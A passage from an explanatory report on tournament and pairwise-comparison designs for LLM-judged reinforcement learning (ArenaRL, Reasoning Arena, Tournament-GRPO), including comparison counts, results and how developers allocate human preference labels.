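| Full comparison | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

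To seed the bracket, the model first writes an anchor attempt by always choosing the most probable next word or word fragment. It then writes seven more attempts with some randomness. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, and the resulting scores set the seeds for the usual bracket. Attempts eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores from all their comparisons.

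For eight attempts, the seeded knockout therefore takes 14 comparisons, while a plain bracket takes seven and the full design takes 28. The saving over the full design grows with group size. For 16 attempts, the seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons instead of 120. When the developers trained with groups of 16, the win rate rose to 41.8%. Thirty comparisons among 16 attempts gave a much better model than 28 among eight, but required generating twice as many attempts.

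The ranking of the designs depends entirely on the Search tasks. On the other four task types, the averages differ by only 1.4 points, and the seeded knockout comes last. The Search gap between the seeded knockout and Swiss pairing is too large to explain by the choice of 50 test tasks alone, but *ArenaRL* reports only one result per design, and a second training run might have given a different one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the bracket from that of the seeding, because it has no seeded Swiss tournament and no unseeded knockout.

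Comparing attempts at all seems to have mattered more than which comparison design was used. Two standard training methods that scored attempts separately reached only 16.4% and 17.2%, although their judge saw only the final answers. Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges, which weakens the evaluation. The LLM judges' verdicts matched human verdicts 73.9% of the time.

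*WATERFALL* (2026), which uses tournaments to select candidates during training, gives another reason to interpret the final results cautiously. At one checkpoint, Swiss pairing chose the same top three as full comparison and cost \$8.48 instead of \$15.40. Yet training with Swiss selection produced the better model. The paper attributes this to the whole course of training and doesn't conclude that Swiss pairing ranks more accurately.

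### Best, median and worst in Reasoning Arena

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons only where a simpler reward fails. When a model practises on problems with known answers, a program can mark each attempt right or wrong. But if all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. An LLM judge then compares the reasoning in those attempts.

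Attempts finish at different times, so waiting to pair them would slow training. Each new attempt is therefore compared with the current best, median and worst. The second attempt has one opponent, the third has two, and the remaining five have three each, which makes at most 18 comparisons instead of the 28 needed for full pairwise comparison. A Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty for extreme scores, converts the results into rewards. This schedule gives every later attempt both strong and weak opponents, whereas a knockout bracket concentrates comparisons on the leaders.

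Zhou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model and tested it on mathematics, science and programming. The average score was 46.3 with right-or-wrong rewards alone, 53.5 with full comparison in the uninformative groups and 53.9 with the shorter schedule. The similar scores for the two schedules suggest that the ten omitted comparisons added little. The 0.4-point lead isn't evidence that fewer comparisons are better, because each schedule scored higher on some tests.

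The judge's separate scores for each attempt raised the average to 51.3. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from giving these groups any useful reward, and the rest from comparing attempts. Unlike *ArenaRL*'s main test, these tests had answers that a program could check, so a model couldn't do well just by giving answers the judge rated highly.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) deals with unlucky draws by repeating the whole knockout. An LLM judge picks the winners from small groups of responses, and each response collects points over several shuffled tournaments.

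These methods would be hard to run with human judges. In *ArenaRL*, with groups of eight, one pass through the 1,626 training queries takes about 23,000 comparisons, and the model can't update until the judge has ranked the current groups. Human judgments are easier to use for training a reward model or checking the LLM judge.

### How developers spend human labels

Developers publish little about how they choose pairs for people to judge. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown. Some teams collect no human preferences and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead.

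Developers who have published their allocations chose many prompts with a few responses each. InstructGPT's reward-model data had 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine ranked responses. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with one prompt and three ranked responses. At eight responses per prompt, the same 450,000 responses would have covered only 56,250 prompts.

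Developers also try to vary the prompts. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes how the developers of an early Qwen model sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for diversity and complexity before people judged the responses. They generated the responses with models of different sizes, partly because varied responses are easier to judge. More data without such care may not help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a reward model trained on a combination of nearly all the popular public preference datasets did worse than one trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

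Lambert explains that preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. Teams therefore collect data in stages as the model improves, and Llama 2's developers did so in 14 stages. If people judge the rounds slowly, the team may replace the model that wrote the responses before a tournament ends. Comparing one pair of responses on each of many prompts takes a single round, and the team can then use a reward model trained on that batch to choose the next pairs.
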